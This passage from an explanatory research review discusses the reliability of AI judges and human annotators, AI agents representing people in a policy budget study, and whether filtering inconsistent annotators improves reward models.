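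Asking the models how confident they were did not solve the problem. Their confidence corresponded much more closely to how often they agreed with their own labels under other designs than to how often they agreed with human annotators. Asking for confidence also raised the share of items marked offensive by 2.3 points. Reiter's team recommends comparing at least two reasonable designs before relying on an estimate, and more if a decision depends on the exact percentage.

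AI judges seem to do better when the criteria are narrow. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used one model to judge 2,400 answers to legal questions on criteria such as correctness and completeness, then repeated the judging with three other models. Of the 1,220 preference pairs built from the first model's judgments, 91.7% kept the same preferred answer and 1.2% reversed. The choice of judge therefore mattered little, although all four models could have made the same mistakes.

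Comparing an AI judge with people is a useful check only if the people's answers are valid. If annotators habitually choose the longer reply, a judge with the same habit will agree with them and pass.

### Agents that take part for people

Researchers have also begun using AI agents in place of members of the public. For *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, recruited 746 Americans through Prolific to help divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. Each participant tried three processes in random order. In one, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then took their place in the discussion. In the third, an AI interviewed the participant and wrote the budget by itself.

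Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when people took part directly, 6.9 when they sent an agent and 6.1 with the single AI. The researchers report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from one of three satisfaction measures, and the same calculation gives about 58% and 40% for the other two.

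Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately. The best argument for the method is that an agent could attend far more meetings than any person, including ones about technical subjects or confidential company information. However, the experiment did not test agents in such meetings.

The study also did not compare agents with a discussion among people, because everyone else in the direct discussion was an AI. Participants' satisfaction doesn't show that an agent said what its participant would have said after hearing the others. Participants changed their own budgets by 15.4 points on average when they took part directly and 13.9 points when an agent took part for them, so attending a discussion may change people's minds in ways their agents can't anticipate. Researchers could test this by comparing each agent's final position with its participant's position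 after a discussion with other people.

The team also ran thousands of discussions in which the agents represented simulated people. Agents had more influence on the final budget when their instructions told them to write longer messages or cooperate less. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those based on Mistral Large had the least. A public process that let people choose and instruct their own agents could therefore favour people with better models or more aggressive instructions.

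In an earlier trial, simulated people and their agents wrote policies in ordinary language, and all 1,000 discussions ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. The researchers changed the task to dividing a budget to force some disagreement. Simulated participants may help find faults in a procedure before real people use it, but this result is a strong reason not to use them to measure how much the public disagrees. Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend using agents to amplify human input, not replace it.

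### Whether cleaner answers produce a better model

Wu's experiment showed that adding enough wrong labels damages a reward model. Removing inconsistent annotators may not improve one, however, because their answers may still contain useful information. Ghafouri and colleagues say the effect of filtering or weighting by consistency is still an open question. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) likewise says the link between annotation quality and the resulting model's performance is unclear.

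The closest test is in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026). The method estimates which response is better in each pair and scores annotators by how well their choices match these estimates. It then revises the estimates, giving more weight to annotators with high scores, and repeats both steps until the results settle. Training gives more weight to pairs on which the reliable annotators agree.

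With the MultiPref dataset and DPO, the method raised a Llama model's win rate from 35.6% to 38.3% on one benchmark and from 43.7% to 46.6% on another. A Qwen model's score on the second benchmark fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Most results improved across two datasets and three training methods, but AI judges score both benchmarks, and no model had more than 8 billion parameters.

Reliability here means agreement with an estimated consensus, not with one's own earlier answers. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "kind" would get a low score in a pool where most people read it as "practical". The method also classified 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties and dropped them, compared with 12% under an ordinary vote. The models may have improved because they trained on fewer mistakes, or because they trained on fewer questions that divide people. If the second explanation is right, the method would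 have removed data that a developer needs to learn what the public thinks about those questions.

Other methods correct the labels instead of the annotators. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes using reward models to decide which preference labels to keep and which to reverse. When the researchers tried two older reward models, people agreed with only 57% of one model's reversals and 61% of the other's. The team's own filter did better, but the comparison shows that automatic correction can easily reverse labels that people got right.

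A direct test of filtering would start with annotators who had all answered some items more than once. Researchers could train one reward model on everyone's answers, another on those of the more consistent half, and a third on the same number of answers from a random half. If the model trained on the consistent half predicted new people's choices better than the one trained on the random half, consistency would be the likely reason, since both had the same amount of data. The researchers should report results for close decisions and minority groups separately, because a model trained on filtered answers could improve on average by doing better only where people already agree.
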